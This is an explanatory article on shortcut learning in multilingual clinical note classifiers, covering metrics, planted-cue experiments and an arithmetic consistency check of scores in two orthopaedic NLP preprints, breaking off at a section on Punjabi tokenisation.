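# Shortcut learning in multilingual clinical text classification: judging whether a high score reflects domain understanding

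## How clinical notes are classified, and what counts as a shortcut

Clinical text classification is the automatic sorting of medical records by their text. A program takes a free-text note, such as a doctor's few lines on a patient with back pain, and returns one label from a fixed list (spinal, hip, bone and so on). The program is usually a language model, which developers first train on ordinary text and then adapt with labelled notes.

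Shortcut learning occurs when such models learn to use any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a clinician would accept it as a reason. For example, a heading that one department prints on all its notes may predict the label as well as the symptoms do. In *Reliability-Oriented Multilingual Orthopedic Diagnosis*, Ali, Li and colleagues (2026) suspected this kind of behaviour when an encoder meant for English scored remarkably well on orthopaedic notes in Hindi and Punjabi.

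### From a note to a label

An encoder is a neural network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers). The encoders common in clinical work descend from BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT is a transformer, a type of network that computes each word's vector from the words around it.

Pretraining comes first, needs no labels, and does not involve diagnosis. Developers take a very large body of text, hide some of the words (about 15% in BERT's case), and adjust the network's weights until it predicts the hidden words well. To fill the gap in "the patient fell and broke her ...", the network has to encode something about grammar and about which words tend to occur together.

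English-centric encoders, such as the original BERT and DistilBERT, are pretrained almost entirely on English text. DistilBERT is a smaller network trained to imitate BERT. Multilingual encoders are pretrained on many languages and use one set of weights for all of them. XLM-RoBERTa covers about a hundred languages, while IndicBERT concentrates on the languages of India.

To make a classifier, an engineer adds a small layer on top of the encoder. The encoder supplies one vector h for the whole note, 768 numbers long in models of BERT's size. The new layer multiplies h by a table of weights W and adds a constant b for each class to give each class a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for spinal, hip and bone become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The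 model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

Before fine-tuning, the weights in W are random and the predictions are useless. During fine-tuning, the model processes a batch of labelled notes, and for each note the training program computes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. For the note above, the loss is 0.41 if the correct label is spinal and 2.41 if it is bone. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set several times. Usually it adjusts every layer of the encoder as well as the new layer, which is how Ali and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT. Researchers use a second portion of the notes, the validation set, to pick the best version of the model, and a third, the test set, to compute the published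 scores.

The loss depends on the label and the probability the model gave it, not on why the model gave that probability. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, traces shortcut learning to the fact that the training task supplies examples and labels but never states what defines a class. The model tends to rely on an irrelevant feature if it is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant ones.

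### Reading the scores

Every common score starts from a count of right and wrong predictions. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through a real case: a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, tried on 894 women. It does not read text, but the arithmetic is the same for notes. With every probability of 10% or more counted as "malignant", the results were these:

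| | Model predicts malignant | Model predicts benign |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour is malignant | 414 | 20 |
| Tumour is benign | 164 | 296 |

Precision is the share of the model's "malignant" predictions that were right, 414 of 578, or 0.72. Recall is the share of malignant tumours that the model labelled malignant, 414 of 434, or 0.95. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.82. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that were right, 710 of 894, or 0.79.

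If benign is the class of interest, precision is 296 of 316 and recall is 296 of 460, so F1 changes to 0.76. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all classes, here 0.79. It gives rare and common classes the same weight, which matters when class sizes are uneven. For example, a program that answers "spinal" for every note in a set of 950 spinal notes and 50 hip notes has an accuracy of 0.95 but a macro-F1 of only 0.49, because its F1 on hip notes is zero.

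AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, cannot be calculated from the table because it uses the model's probabilities without a cut-off. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen malignant case a higher probability of malignancy than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the tumour model scored 0.91. With more than two classes, AUROC is computed for each class against the rest.

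A model can have a good AUROC even when its probabilities are badly wrong. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability by 100 leaves AUROC unchanged. The tumour model underestimated the risk of malignancy overall, with 23% more malignancies than the sum of its probabilities. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this kind of error. For a classifier with several labels, ECE is usually calculated by grouping predictions by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model is 90% confident on 100 notes and right on 80 of them, and 60% confident on another 100 and right on 55, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.075. Grouping the predictions differently can change the ECE.

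Van Calster and colleagues advise against F1 for medical models, partly because it ignores true negatives. They prefer AUROC together with a calibration plot and a measure of clinical usefulness. This is good advice, but it does not help detect shortcuts, because all these scores compare predictions with labels and do not take the content of the note into account. A model that relies on letterheads can therefore get the same scores as one that relies on symptoms.

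### What makes a feature a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Its toy example is a small network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers changed the layout. Either location or shape was enough to classify the training pictures, and the network had learned location.

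The 2024 survey instead defines shortcuts relative to the task. Any correlation between the label and a feature irrelevant to the task is spurious, and a shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Some of these correlations exist in the world at large, such as water birds tending to appear in front of water. Others come from how the data was collected, as when only the water bird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Clinical notes contain both kinds. Old age is correlated with hip fractures in any hospital, but a template heading is correlated with them only where the hip clinic uses that template.

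Whether age is a shortcut depends on what the label is supposed to rest on, which a clinician has to decide. A cue can also be a shortcut under one definition but not the other. An irrelevant cue that held in every hospital would count as a shortcut for the survey but would never fail the test that Geirhos and colleagues propose. A sound cue, such as a local abbreviation for a slipped disc, may fail that test at a hospital that uses a different abbreviation. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition. For judging a clinical classifier, it makes sense to call a cue a shortcut only if it predicts the label in the dataset without justifying it clinically, and fails when the data change. Cues like age usually do fail somewhere, for example on a young patient with a broken hip.

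A correlation in the data is a shortcut only if the model relies on it. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, makes this distinction. An attribute is correlated with a label if knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label, but the trained classifier may rely on only some of these attributes. Identifying the template heading as a shortcut therefore requires showing that the model uses it, as well as that it correlates with the label.

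A fine-tuned encoder can readily learn a shortcut planted in its training data. In one experiment in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) took short texts with four emotion labels and added the word "honestly" to none of the neutral texts, a third of the amused ones, two thirds of the joyful ones and all of the excited ones. After fine-tuning on these texts, BERT had an accuracy of 0.914 on test texts with the same pattern, but only 0.203 when the pattern was reversed, which is below the 0.25 expected from guessing among the four labels at random.

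A cue can also be a category or a writing style, which is harder to spot than a single word. In another version, each text opened with a sentence saying where the author wrote it, and the emotion label determined whether the place was a country or a city. The test texts used countries and cities that did not appear in training. Accuracy fell from 0.915 to 0.337 when the link between place type and label was reversed, so BERT had learned the category and not just the names. When the cue was formal or casual style, accuracy fell from 0.891 to 0.302. A clinical dataset would contain a similar style cue if one careful doctor wrote up most of the spinal cases, and a search for give-away words would not find it.

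Zhou and colleagues planted the cues at full strength and then reversed them, so these figures should not be read as forecasts. A natural cue is likely to be weaker and may vanish at the next hospital rather than reverse. The experiment does show that ordinary fine-tuning offers little protection when such a cue is present. The problem also extends beyond planted cues and BERT. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) lists shortcuts in settings from chest X-rays to large language models.

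### Overfitting, leakage and confounding

Three other problems are easily mistaken for shortcut learning. One is overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training notes that do not recur even in fresh notes from the same source. An overfitted model therefore scores lower on the ordinary test set than on its training notes. A shortcut does recur in fresh notes from that source, so relying on it raises the ordinary test score.

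*AI-driven healthcare*, a review of medical AI, describes leakage as information from the validation or test data entering training, for instance because notes on one patient are on both sides of the split. *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* adds near-duplicates, where a test item is almost identical to one in the training set, and treats leakage as another signal that models exploit as a shortcut. It is better to treat leakage separately, as a fault in the test, because it makes the score too high even as an estimate for new patients at the same hospital. If the split is clean, a model that relies on a shortcut may still get a score that is a fair estimate for that hospital but no guide to its performance at any other.

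A confounder is a common cause that makes two things correlate even though neither causes the other. For example, a hospital may both shape the wording of its notes and see more of one diagnosis. Machine-learning papers often use "confounder" to mean "shortcut", a habit the 2024 survey advises against. Confounding can make a shortcut possible, but so can other causal relationships. If a note mentions the brace that the doctor prescribed for a spinal complaint, the brace is an effect of the diagnosis. A model that relies on it will fail on notes that doctors write before they prescribe anything.

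### Domain understanding, and why a same-source test cannot establish it

For testing purposes, "domain understanding" can mean that a model's predictions follow the clinical content that justifies the label and stay the same when incidental features change. This definition makes no claim about the model's inner life. For example, the label should change if a note is edited to place the pain and its associated findings in the hip instead of the lower back, but not if only the template, date format or doctor's phrasing changes.

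A test set from the same source as the training set cannot show whether a classifier relies on a shortcut, however large the test set is. Suppose one rule relies on symptoms and another on template headings, and the two give the same answer on 98% of a hospital's notes. Their accuracies on those notes can differ by at most two percentage points. Increasing the test set from 1,000 notes to 100,000 makes the estimate more precise but does not change that limit. The remaining 2% of notes would distinguish the rules, but an average score does not show them separately, and a tester has to suspect the headings before looking for them. Geirhos and colleagues say that tests on data from the same distribution cannot distinguish such rules, and Pathak and colleagues count random splitting among the causes of the problem because it puts the same biases in both the training and test sets.

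Medical statisticians have long distinguished internal from external validation. Internal validation tests a model on the population that supplied its training data, while external validation tests it on data from a different place, period or setting. Only external validation can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, and only if the cue differs in the new data.

### Why notes outside English are exposed

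External validation needs notes from other institutions, which are hard to get in any language. *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* (Kayira, Elyazori and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 226 studies published between January 2014 and March 2024. Of these, 161 (71%) used documents from a single institution, and none used documents from more than one country. Only 28 (12%) used a public collection of notes or released their own. Researchers split their data at random in all but a few studies, and they tested a system on outside data in only 21 (9%). The datasets were also small, with a median of 838 documents for training and 300 for testing.

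Of those 226 studies, 156 used English notes and the other 70 covered all other languages. The review included only publications in English, so the true share of other languages may be higher. Earlier counts found a larger share of English. *Clinical Natural Language Processing in languages other than English* (Névéol, Dalianis and colleagues, 2018) put other languages at almost 10% of the publications it found. *From admission to discharge* (Klug, Beckh and colleagues, 2024) found English data in 419 of about 480 medical papers from 2018 to 2022. *Year 2024* (Grouin and Grabar, 2026) reports that English still leads and gives the rather circular explanation that researchers work on English because the datasets and models are there.

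Even a rich country's language with roughly 100 million native speakers may have few clinical documents available to researchers. For German, Hahn (2025), in *Clinical document corpora*, counted 32 distinct collections of real clinical documents. Outsiders can hope for access to five, and only two of those come with a standard agreement. In one of the two, the compilers shuffled the sentences to protect privacy, so the original documents cannot be read as a whole. The obstacle is mostly legal. European law requires patients' explicit consent before their data leave the hospital, and German hospitals, wary of lawsuits, usually refuse to share them. As a result, a reader who doubts a published score cannot open the notes, look for duplicates or try a simpler model.

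Some researchers use substitutes for real notes. They translate English notes by machine or write artificial ones, as in *Multilingual Artificial Datasets for AI-Driven Cardiology* (2026). Outsiders can usually obtain these texts more easily than real notes, though some come with conditions. The German translations that Hahn lists require the same kind of data use agreement as the American notes they were made from, and the compilers of one artificial collection, taken from medical textbooks, cannot share it directly because the publishers hold the rights. It is less clear how well substitutes represent real notes. Hahn reports encouraging results for English, French and Norwegian but a poor one for German, and complains that there is no proper standard for the comparison.

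Other researchers filter the notes they already have. Ali and colleagues cut their collection from over 60,000 notes per language to about 45,000 by removing duplicates, thin records and inconsistent labels. Each step is defensible, and removing duplicates guards against leakage. But thin and ambiguous notes are also the hard ones, where a clinical reading and a crude cue are most likely to lead to different labels. Removing them makes it harder to tell from a score which of the two a model relies on.

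## The orthopaedic study that raised the question, and whether its figures add up

Ali and colleagues described the orthopaedic study in two preprints of May 2026. The first contains the suspicion about DistilBERT, the English-centric encoder that scored so well on Hindi and Punjabi notes. The second, *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes the same notes and models in more detail but reports different scores. It makes sense to check whether a score is right before asking why it is high, and simple arithmetic on the tables shows that several of these scores cannot be right.

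### The notes, the labels and the models

The notes come from a large hospital in Pakistan, where clinicians wrote them in English, Hindi (in Devanagari script) or Punjabi (in Gurmukhi). Each record holds a short free-text complaint, its language and one of six labels: spinal, musculoskeletal, bone, hip, other or unknown. "Unknown" means the note has too little evidence for any other label. A team of orthopaedic physicians reviewed the labels.

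Ali and colleagues built two benchmarks from these records. The natural-prevalence set has 134,979 notes, about 45,000 per language, and keeps the class frequencies of the source records, which differ greatly between languages. The controlled set has 18,000 notes, with exactly 1,000 for each label in each language. They split both sets into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, keeping the proportions of languages and labels the same in each part. The controlled test set therefore has 900 notes per language, or 150 per label.

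The team fine-tuned five encoders: DistilBERT, three multilingual baselines (XLM-RoBERTa, IndicBERT and Microsoft's mDeBERTa), and their own design, IndicBERT-HPA. IndicBERT-HPA adds a small network, called an adapter, after IndicBERT, with separate adapters for Hindi and Punjabi. The adapter takes the note's vector h of 768 numbers, compresses it to 512, expands it back to 768 and adds the result to h. It uses no adapter for English notes. All five encoders were trained the same way, with at most ten passes over the training notes, and the team repeated the training with three random seeds.

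The study also tests three large language models from 2023, DeepSeek LLM 7B Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct and Zephyr 7B, each with about seven billion weights. Ali and colleagues used them zero-shot, without any training on labelled notes. They gave each model the six labels in English and the note in its original language, and asked for one label and a level of confidence. They counted an answer as wrong if it did not match exactly one label. On the controlled set, the models' accuracy ranged from 0.19 to 0.31, while random guessing would give 0.17. The team cautions that these results do not apply to language models adapted to the task. They apply even less to the much stronger models of late 2026.

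### The claim about DistilBERT

In the first preprint, the team says it has shown that DistilBERT's high Hindi and Punjabi scores come from "aggressive task supervision and the controlled structure of the benchmark" rather than real multilingual or medical modelling. Task supervision here means fine-tuning on labelled notes. The controlled structure is presumably the equal number of notes per label.

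This suspicion is reasonable, but showing that it is correct would take an ablation, an experiment that removes the suspected cause and measures what changes. Neither preprint reports one. The team could, for example, have fine-tuned DistilBERT on far fewer notes, trained only the added layer while keeping the encoder's weights fixed, or changed only the class sizes. DistilBERT does score lower on the natural-prevalence set, but that set differs from the controlled one in size, class frequencies and training notes, so the comparison does not isolate a cause.

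Supervision also cannot by itself explain why DistilBERT, an encoder meant for English, beat IndicBERT, which is meant for Indian languages, in Hindi. All five encoders had the same supervision, but in Hindi DistilBERT reached a macro-F1 of 0.81, IndicBERT 0.67 and mDeBERTa 0.39. Fine-tuning may well still be necessary for DistilBERT's score.

The second preprint does not repeat the claim. It uses DistilBERT only to examine how far fine-tuning can make up for a mismatch in language and subject. The team does not say why it dropped the stronger claim.

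### How to check scores without the data

Scores computed from the same predictions constrain one another. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, turn this into a general test of whether any table of right and wrong predictions could fit the stated size of the test set and give all the published scores after rounding. With two classes, a program can try every possible table. If none fits, chance cannot explain the mismatch, so either the scores or the description of the experiment must be wrong.

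In one case, Fazekas and Kovács checked a paper on predicting premature birth from electrical recordings of the uterus. The dataset had 38 premature and 262 other recordings. The paper reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a recall of 0.9139 on premature births and a recall of 0.9733 on the others, averaged over five test portions. Fazekas and Kovács checked all 918 ways of distributing the recordings among the five portions, and none could give these scores. The scores were possible if the dataset had 244 premature recordings, the number the researchers had after adding artificial ones. This agreed with an earlier replication study, which had concluded that artificial near-copies had probably ended up in both the training and test data.

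*mlscorecheck* (2023) presents free software for such tests, including tests for more than two classes. Checking the orthopaedic tables hardly requires it. The four checks below, and the smaller ones alongside them, are calculations from the tables in the two preprints, neither of which includes the checks themselves.

### Check 1: F1 against precision and recall

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it always lies between the two. For DistilBERT on Hindi spinal notes, the first preprint gives an F1 of 0.921, which is higher than both the precision (0.712) and the recall (0.856).

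The published scores are means over several runs, but averaging cannot explain the discrepancy. In each run, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it cannot exceed their ordinary average, (precision + recall) / 2. The mean F1 is therefore at most (0.712 + 0.856) / 2, or 0.784.

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved a slightly tighter limit: the average of several F1 scores never exceeds the harmonic mean of the average precision and the average recall. They were averaging over classes, but the algebra is the same for runs. Here the limit is 2 × 0.712 × 0.856 / (0.712 + 0.856) = 0.777. The second preprint gives the same figure as the F1.

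The Hindi spinal score is one of many inconsistent scores. The first preprint has 90 per-class F1 scores for the controlled set (five encoders, six labels, three languages), and 68 of them are too high because they exceed the average of the precision and recall printed beside them. A few others are too low. For example, IndicBERT-HPA's F1 on English "unknown" notes is 0.652, which is below both its precision (0.704) and its recall (0.845).

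The summary scores do not follow from the class scores either. The first preprint reports a macro-F1 of 0.892 for DistilBERT in Hindi, but its six Hindi F1 scores average 0.838. "Macro-F1" has two meanings, and neither explains 0.892. Some researchers average the F1 scores of the classes, as this reference does. Others average precision and recall over the classes and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz and Burst show that the second method never gives a lower result than the first and can give one up to 0.5 higher. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) lists several papers that use the second method. For DistilBERT in Hindi, it gives 0.812.

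The two meanings of macro-F1 do explain a different discrepancy between the preprints. In the second preprint, Ali and colleagues define macro-F1 as the average of the class F1 scores, and their encoder results follow that definition, but their language model results do not. For DeepSeek on Hindi notes in the controlled set, they give a precision of 0.3481, a recall of 0.3100 and an F1 of 0.3279, which is the harmonic mean of the averaged precision and recall. The first preprint gave an F1 of 0.2837, which is possible under their definition, so the newer figure may be the less faithful one in this row. Either way, the language models score far below the better encoders.

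### Check 2: accuracy against recall

Accuracy is the average of the classes' recalls, weighted by class size. When all classes are the same size, accuracy equals the mean recall.

Accuracy and mean recall can differ when classes are unequal in size. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which a model sorts 100 cases into three classes with an accuracy of 80.0% but a mean recall of only 74.4%, because it finds just half of the cases in one class. The two measures cannot differ in the controlled orthopaedic set, because each label has 150 test notes in each language.

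DistilBERT's six recalls on Punjabi notes are 0.778, 0.725, 0.779, 0.870, 0.773 and 0.764, with a mean of 0.78. The first preprint gives an accuracy of 0.90.

Unequal class sizes cannot explain an accuracy of 0.90. Accuracy is the average of the class recalls, weighted by class size, so it cannot exceed the largest recall, which is 0.870. Fazekas and Kovács found the same problem in a much-cited paper on skin lesions, where the reported accuracy was higher than the recall on both classes.

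The first preprint's summary table, which contains the 0.90, probably comes from single runs on 600 notes per language, not from the runs behind the class tables. On a test set of 600 notes, accuracy can only be a multiple of 1/600. Of the table's 15 accuracies, 13 match such a multiple to all four decimals (0.9017 is 541/600, and 0.8083 is 485/600), whereas only about one in 15 would by chance. A mix-up of experiments would be a fairly innocent explanation, but it would also mean that readers who compared the summary table with the class tables were comparing results from different runs.

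On a balanced set, accuracy should equal mean recall. In the second preprint, the two are equal for every encoder on the controlled set, including DistilBERT in Punjabi, at 0.78. The language model scores still fail this check. Zephyr has an accuracy of 0.2028 but a mean recall of 0.2000, with a mean precision of 0.0406, and all three scores are identical in Hindi and Punjabi.

A program that gives the same answer to every note would get these scores if the set had five labels instead of six. It would have a recall of 1 on one label and 0 on the other four, so its mean recall would be 1/5. If that label makes up 20.28% of the notes, accuracy is 0.2028 and mean precision is a fifth of that, or 0.0406. With six equal classes, accuracy and mean recall would both be 0.167. It seems that the language models were tested somewhat differently from the encoders, and that Zephyr was not really classifying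 the Hindi and Punjabi notes.

### Check 3: AUROC against recall and false positives

The third check uses the geometry of the ROC curve. For a label such as spinal, the model calls a note spinal when its spinal probability is above some cut-off. As the cut-off falls from 1 to 0, recall t and the false-positive rate f (the share of non-spinal notes that the model calls spinal) both rise from 0 to 1. The ROC curve plots t against f, and AUROC is the area under it.

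This curve never goes down. If it passes through a point with false-positive rate f and recall t, its height is at least t everywhere to the right of that point, over a width of 1 − f. The area under the curve is therefore at least t(1 − f).

We can apply this to IndicBERT's results on Hindi spinal notes. Its recall of 0.720 means it found 108 of the 150 spinal notes. Its precision of 0.657 means it labelled about 164 notes as spinal, 56 of them wrongly. The Hindi test set has 750 non-spinal notes, so f is about 56/750, or 0.075. The AUROC should then be at least 0.720 × 0.925, or about 0.67, but both preprints give 0.468, which is slightly worse than guessing.

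The other five labels are similar. The calculated minimum averages about 0.62 across all six, while the published values average 0.475. IndicBERT's macro-F1 on the same notes is 0.667. A model that ranks notes no better than chance should not reach that score with six labels to choose from.

This is strong evidence of an error, but not quite proof. The classifier picks the label with the highest probability instead of applying a cut-off, so its recall and false-positive rate may not fall on the ROC curve. Suppose a spinal note gets a probability of 0.25 for spinal and 0.15 for each of the other five labels, while a hip note gets 0.55 for hip and 0.45 for spinal. The model labels both correctly, but the hip note has the higher spinal probability, which lowers the AUROC for the spinal label.

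If nearly all pairs of notes were like this, a low AUROC could coexist with a decent F1. But for each of the six labels, IndicBERT would have to give the label only a modest probability on the notes it labels correctly, and come close to wrongly choosing it on most of the others. The probabilities for a note add up to 1, so a typical hip note cannot be a near miss for five other labels. An error in computing the AUROC is much more likely. For instance, a program that scored each label with another label's column of probabilities would tend to give values a little below 0.5. That is only a guess, and the team would have to check its code.

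The check works only where recall is fairly high. mDeBERTa's AUROC values are also near 0.48, but its recalls are around 0.4 or lower, so the minimum AUROC is too low to contradict the reported values.

The first preprint's summary table gives IndicBERT a quite believable AUROC of 0.735 in Hindi. The second preprint replaces it with 0.475, the average of the six class values. The new figure agrees with the class tables, but the problem lies in those tables. In the first preprint, the team took the near-chance AUROC values as a sign that multilingual pretraining was not enough. Those values cannot support that conclusion, although the F1 scores still put IndicBERT well behind DistilBERT.

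### Check 4: a random subset against the full test set

The second preprint also reports a filter that runs after IndicBERT-HPA. The filter accepts a prediction only if the model's confidence is at least 0.60, the note mentions symptoms that support the label, and the text has no warning signs such as an unexpected script. It sends all other predictions to a human. Ali and colleagues tested the filter on 5,000 notes, which they describe as a random selection from the natural-prevalence test set.

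On the full test set, IndicBERT-HPA has an accuracy of 87.9%. On the 5,000 notes, without the filter, it has 71.5%.

A random subset should give nearly the same accuracy as the set it comes from. The usual size of the difference, the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n the number of notes. With p = 0.879 and n = 5,000, this is 0.0046, or about half a percentage point. The actual difference is 16.4 points, about 35 standard errors, and chance practically never produces a difference of more than four or five.

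Counting errors leads to the same conclusion. The full test set has about 20,250 notes, so an accuracy of 87.9% means about 2,450 errors. The subset, a quarter of the notes, has about 1,425 errors, which would be 58% of the total. The model would then have to be right on 93% of the remaining notes.

The mix of languages does not explain the subset's lower accuracy. The subset has nearly equal numbers of notes in each language, and accuracy is lower in all three: 73.2% against 87.3% in English, 71.8% against 88.5% in Hindi and 69.5% against 88.0% in Punjabi.

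Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the two results differ. They ask readers to use the lower one only as a baseline for the filter, and they call the subset a stress test. But a stress test needs hard cases, and a random subset would be no harder than the full test set. Perhaps the selection was not random, the predictions came from a different version of the model, or the full-test scores are wrong. Checking the arithmetic does not reveal which explanation is right, because each set of figures is consistent on its own. For example, weighting the full-test recalls by class size gives the published accuracies in English and Punjabi.

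The difference matters for the study's main practical result. With the filter, the system accepts 72.3% of the subset's notes and is right on 84.4% of those. This is clearly better than 71.5%, but lower than the 87.9% that the same model is supposed to reach on all the notes with no filter.

### How far to trust the corrected scores

DistilBERT's scores on the controlled set changed considerably between the two preprints:

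| Language | Macro-F1, first preprint | Macro-F1, second preprint | Accuracy, first preprint | Accuracy, second preprint | AUROC, first preprint | AUROC, second preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.790 | 0.695 | 0.808 | 0.682 | 0.799 | 0.916 |
| Hindi | 0.892 | 0.810 | 0.882 | 0.843 | 0.873 | 0.918 |
| Punjabi | 0.842 | 0.792 | 0.902 | 0.782 | 0.829 | 0.912 |

The second preprint's figures are the better ones to use because they at least follow from the class tables, but they have not passed an independent test. The precision, recall and AUROC values for each class are the same in both preprints. Ali and colleagues state that they calculated the new F1 scores from the published precision and recall, so the new scores agree with check 1 by construction and would carry over any errors in those values.

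The reported precision and recall figures cannot all be right. The classifier gives each note exactly one label, so it makes 900 predictions on 900 notes. Each label has 150 notes, of which the classifier gets 150 × recall right. Dividing that by precision gives the number of times it predicted the label. These numbers should add up to 900 over the six labels, but for DistilBERT they add up to 977 in Hindi, 870 in English and 876 in Punjabi. Rounding errors are far too small to explain the differences.

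Some of the recalls are also impossible under the design the team describes. Three runs on 150 notes give 450 predictions per label, so the mean recall must be a multiple of 1/450. DistilBERT's recall on Punjabi hip notes is given as 0.870, but the nearest possible values are 0.869 (391/450) and 0.871 (392/450). Seven of DistilBERT's 18 recalls are impossible for this reason. The team must have used a different number of test notes or runs, or put the figures through a further step that neither preprint mentions.

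The expected calibration errors (ECEs) are identical in both preprints for all 15 combinations of encoder and language, although the accuracies changed. ECE can never be smaller than the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy. DistilBERT's ECE in Punjabi is 0.022, so its average confidence must be between 0.88 and 0.92 with the old accuracy of 0.902, and between 0.76 and 0.80 with the new accuracy of 0.782. Unless the average confidence happened to fall by about as much as the accuracy, the old ECE can't be correct for the new accuracy. The first preprint describes DistilBERT's calibration as brittle, but we can't tell from these figures whether it is.

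The published standard deviations are also unreliable as error bars. In the class tables for the natural-prevalence set, every precision, recall and AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.020, for rare and common labels alike. Three runs of a real model would give standard deviations that vary considerably from one score to the next.

These discrepancies probably matter little to the question of whether DistilBERT does well in Hindi. If the Hindi recalls are right and all the precisions are too low by the same factor, raising the precisions until the predictions add up to 900 gives a macro-F1 of about 0.84. If the precisions are right and the recalls are too high, lowering the recalls to reach the same total gives about 0.78. These are rough estimates that assume the errors are spread evenly, but both are far above the roughly 0.17 expected from guessing. Until someone reruns the experiment,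 it seems fair to put DistilBERT's macro-F1 in Hindi at about 0.8 and ignore the third decimal.

### What still needs explaining

Ali and colleagues are fairly open about their study's limits. They tested the filter only on past records, and only on the 5,000 notes. They used language models without adapting them to the task. The study covers one specialty and three languages, and the mix of diagnoses differs so much between the languages that, in their view, differences in scores may reflect language, class frequencies, documentation habits or how the notes were collected. They call for tests with matched class frequencies and with notes from other institutions. The notes are not public, but qualified researchers can request them, and the team has promised to release the code with a later version. They discuss only one of the inconsistencies in the tables, the gap between the subset and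 the full test set.

The corrected scores also make the original puzzle look rather different. These are the macro-F1 scores of all five encoders on the controlled set, from the second preprint:

| Encoder | English | Hindi | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.695 | 0.810 | 0.792 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.672 | 0.819 | 0.769 |
| IndicBERT | 0.525 | 0.667 | 0.591 |
| mDeBERTa | 0.318 | 0.394 | 0.393 |
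| IndicBERT-HPA | 0.808 | 0.844 | 0.801 |

DistilBERT's Hindi score is no longer close to 0.9, but it is still almost level with that of the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa. DistilBERT also does better in Hindi and Punjabi than in English, the language it was built for. Its English and Hindi accuracies differ by about eight standard errors on test sets of 900 notes, which is too large a difference to be explained by chance in sampling.

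All five encoders also do better in Hindi than in English. These encoders had very different pretraining, so something about the Hindi notes or their labels probably makes them easier to classify. The notes might describe symptoms more clearly, be more repetitive, or contain cues that happen to go with the labels. Equal class sizes cannot explain the difference, because the English notes in the controlled set have them too.

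## What an encoder can use in a language it was not built for

An encoder can use whatever makes the Hindi notes easier to classify only if the tokeniser preserves it. A tokeniser is a program that cuts text into pieces, called tokens, using a fixed list called the vocabulary. Developers compile this list before pretraining, usually from the pretraining text, so an English encoder has a mostly English vocabulary. Anything in a note that the vocabulary cannot represent is lost before the text reaches the neural network.

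### A Hindi sentence in an English vocabulary

BERT's tokeniser works in two stages, which Apache OpenNLP's *Class BertTokenizer* reproduces. The first evens out spaces, separates punctuation and, in "uncased" models, lowercases the text and strips accents. The second, called WordPiece, finds the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of a word, then the longest that matches the beginning of what is left, and so on. A common English word is usually a single entry, while a rare one such as "osteophytes" is split into several. If no entry matches at some point, WordPiece replaces the entire word with an "unknown" token, which is the same for every word and so holds no information about the one it replaced.

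Accent stripping does little harm in English, where it turns "café" into "cafe". But in Devanagari, most vowels inside a word are signs attached to a consonant, and the tokeniser deletes many of them as if they were accents. For example, it turns कमर में दर्द है (*kamar mein dard hai*), "there is pain in the lower back", into कमर म दरद ह. The word for the lower back is unchanged and the word for pain loses only the sign that joins two of its consonants, but "in" and "is" are each reduced to a single letter.

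Other words turn into unrelated words. पैर ("leg" or "foot") becomes पर ("on"), and कूल्हे ("hip", in the form used before "in") becomes कलह ("strife"). Signs that take up their own space on the line, such as ा and ो, remain.

In the Hugging Face forum thread *BERT WordPiece Tokenizer*, a user found the same losses in the uncased version of multilingual BERT, while the cased version kept the signs. Developers of encoders for these scripts therefore switch off the step that removes them, as in *punjabi-bert / tokenizer_config.json*, the settings file of L3Cube-Pune's Punjabi BERT. A cased English model also keeps the signs, but if its vocabulary lacks one, the whole word becomes unknown.

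The tokeniser still has to match the stripped sentence to its vocabulary. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran Hindi Wikipedia text through the tokeniser of English BERT, whose vocabulary DistilBERT inherits. The output averaged 1.98 tokens per word, and 12.06% of the tokens were unknown. Each unknown token replaces a whole word, so about 24% of the words were lost. The remaining words were split into about 2.3 pieces each.

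The vocabulary must therefore contain most of the common Devanagari letters, though probably few whole Hindi words. If it has the five letters in the example, the encoder receives eight tokens, क-म-र, म, द-र-द and ह. These tokens represent the sentence poorly, but they differ from the tokens for a sentence about the knee, which is enough for a classifier to separate the two.

### The same sentence in Punjabi

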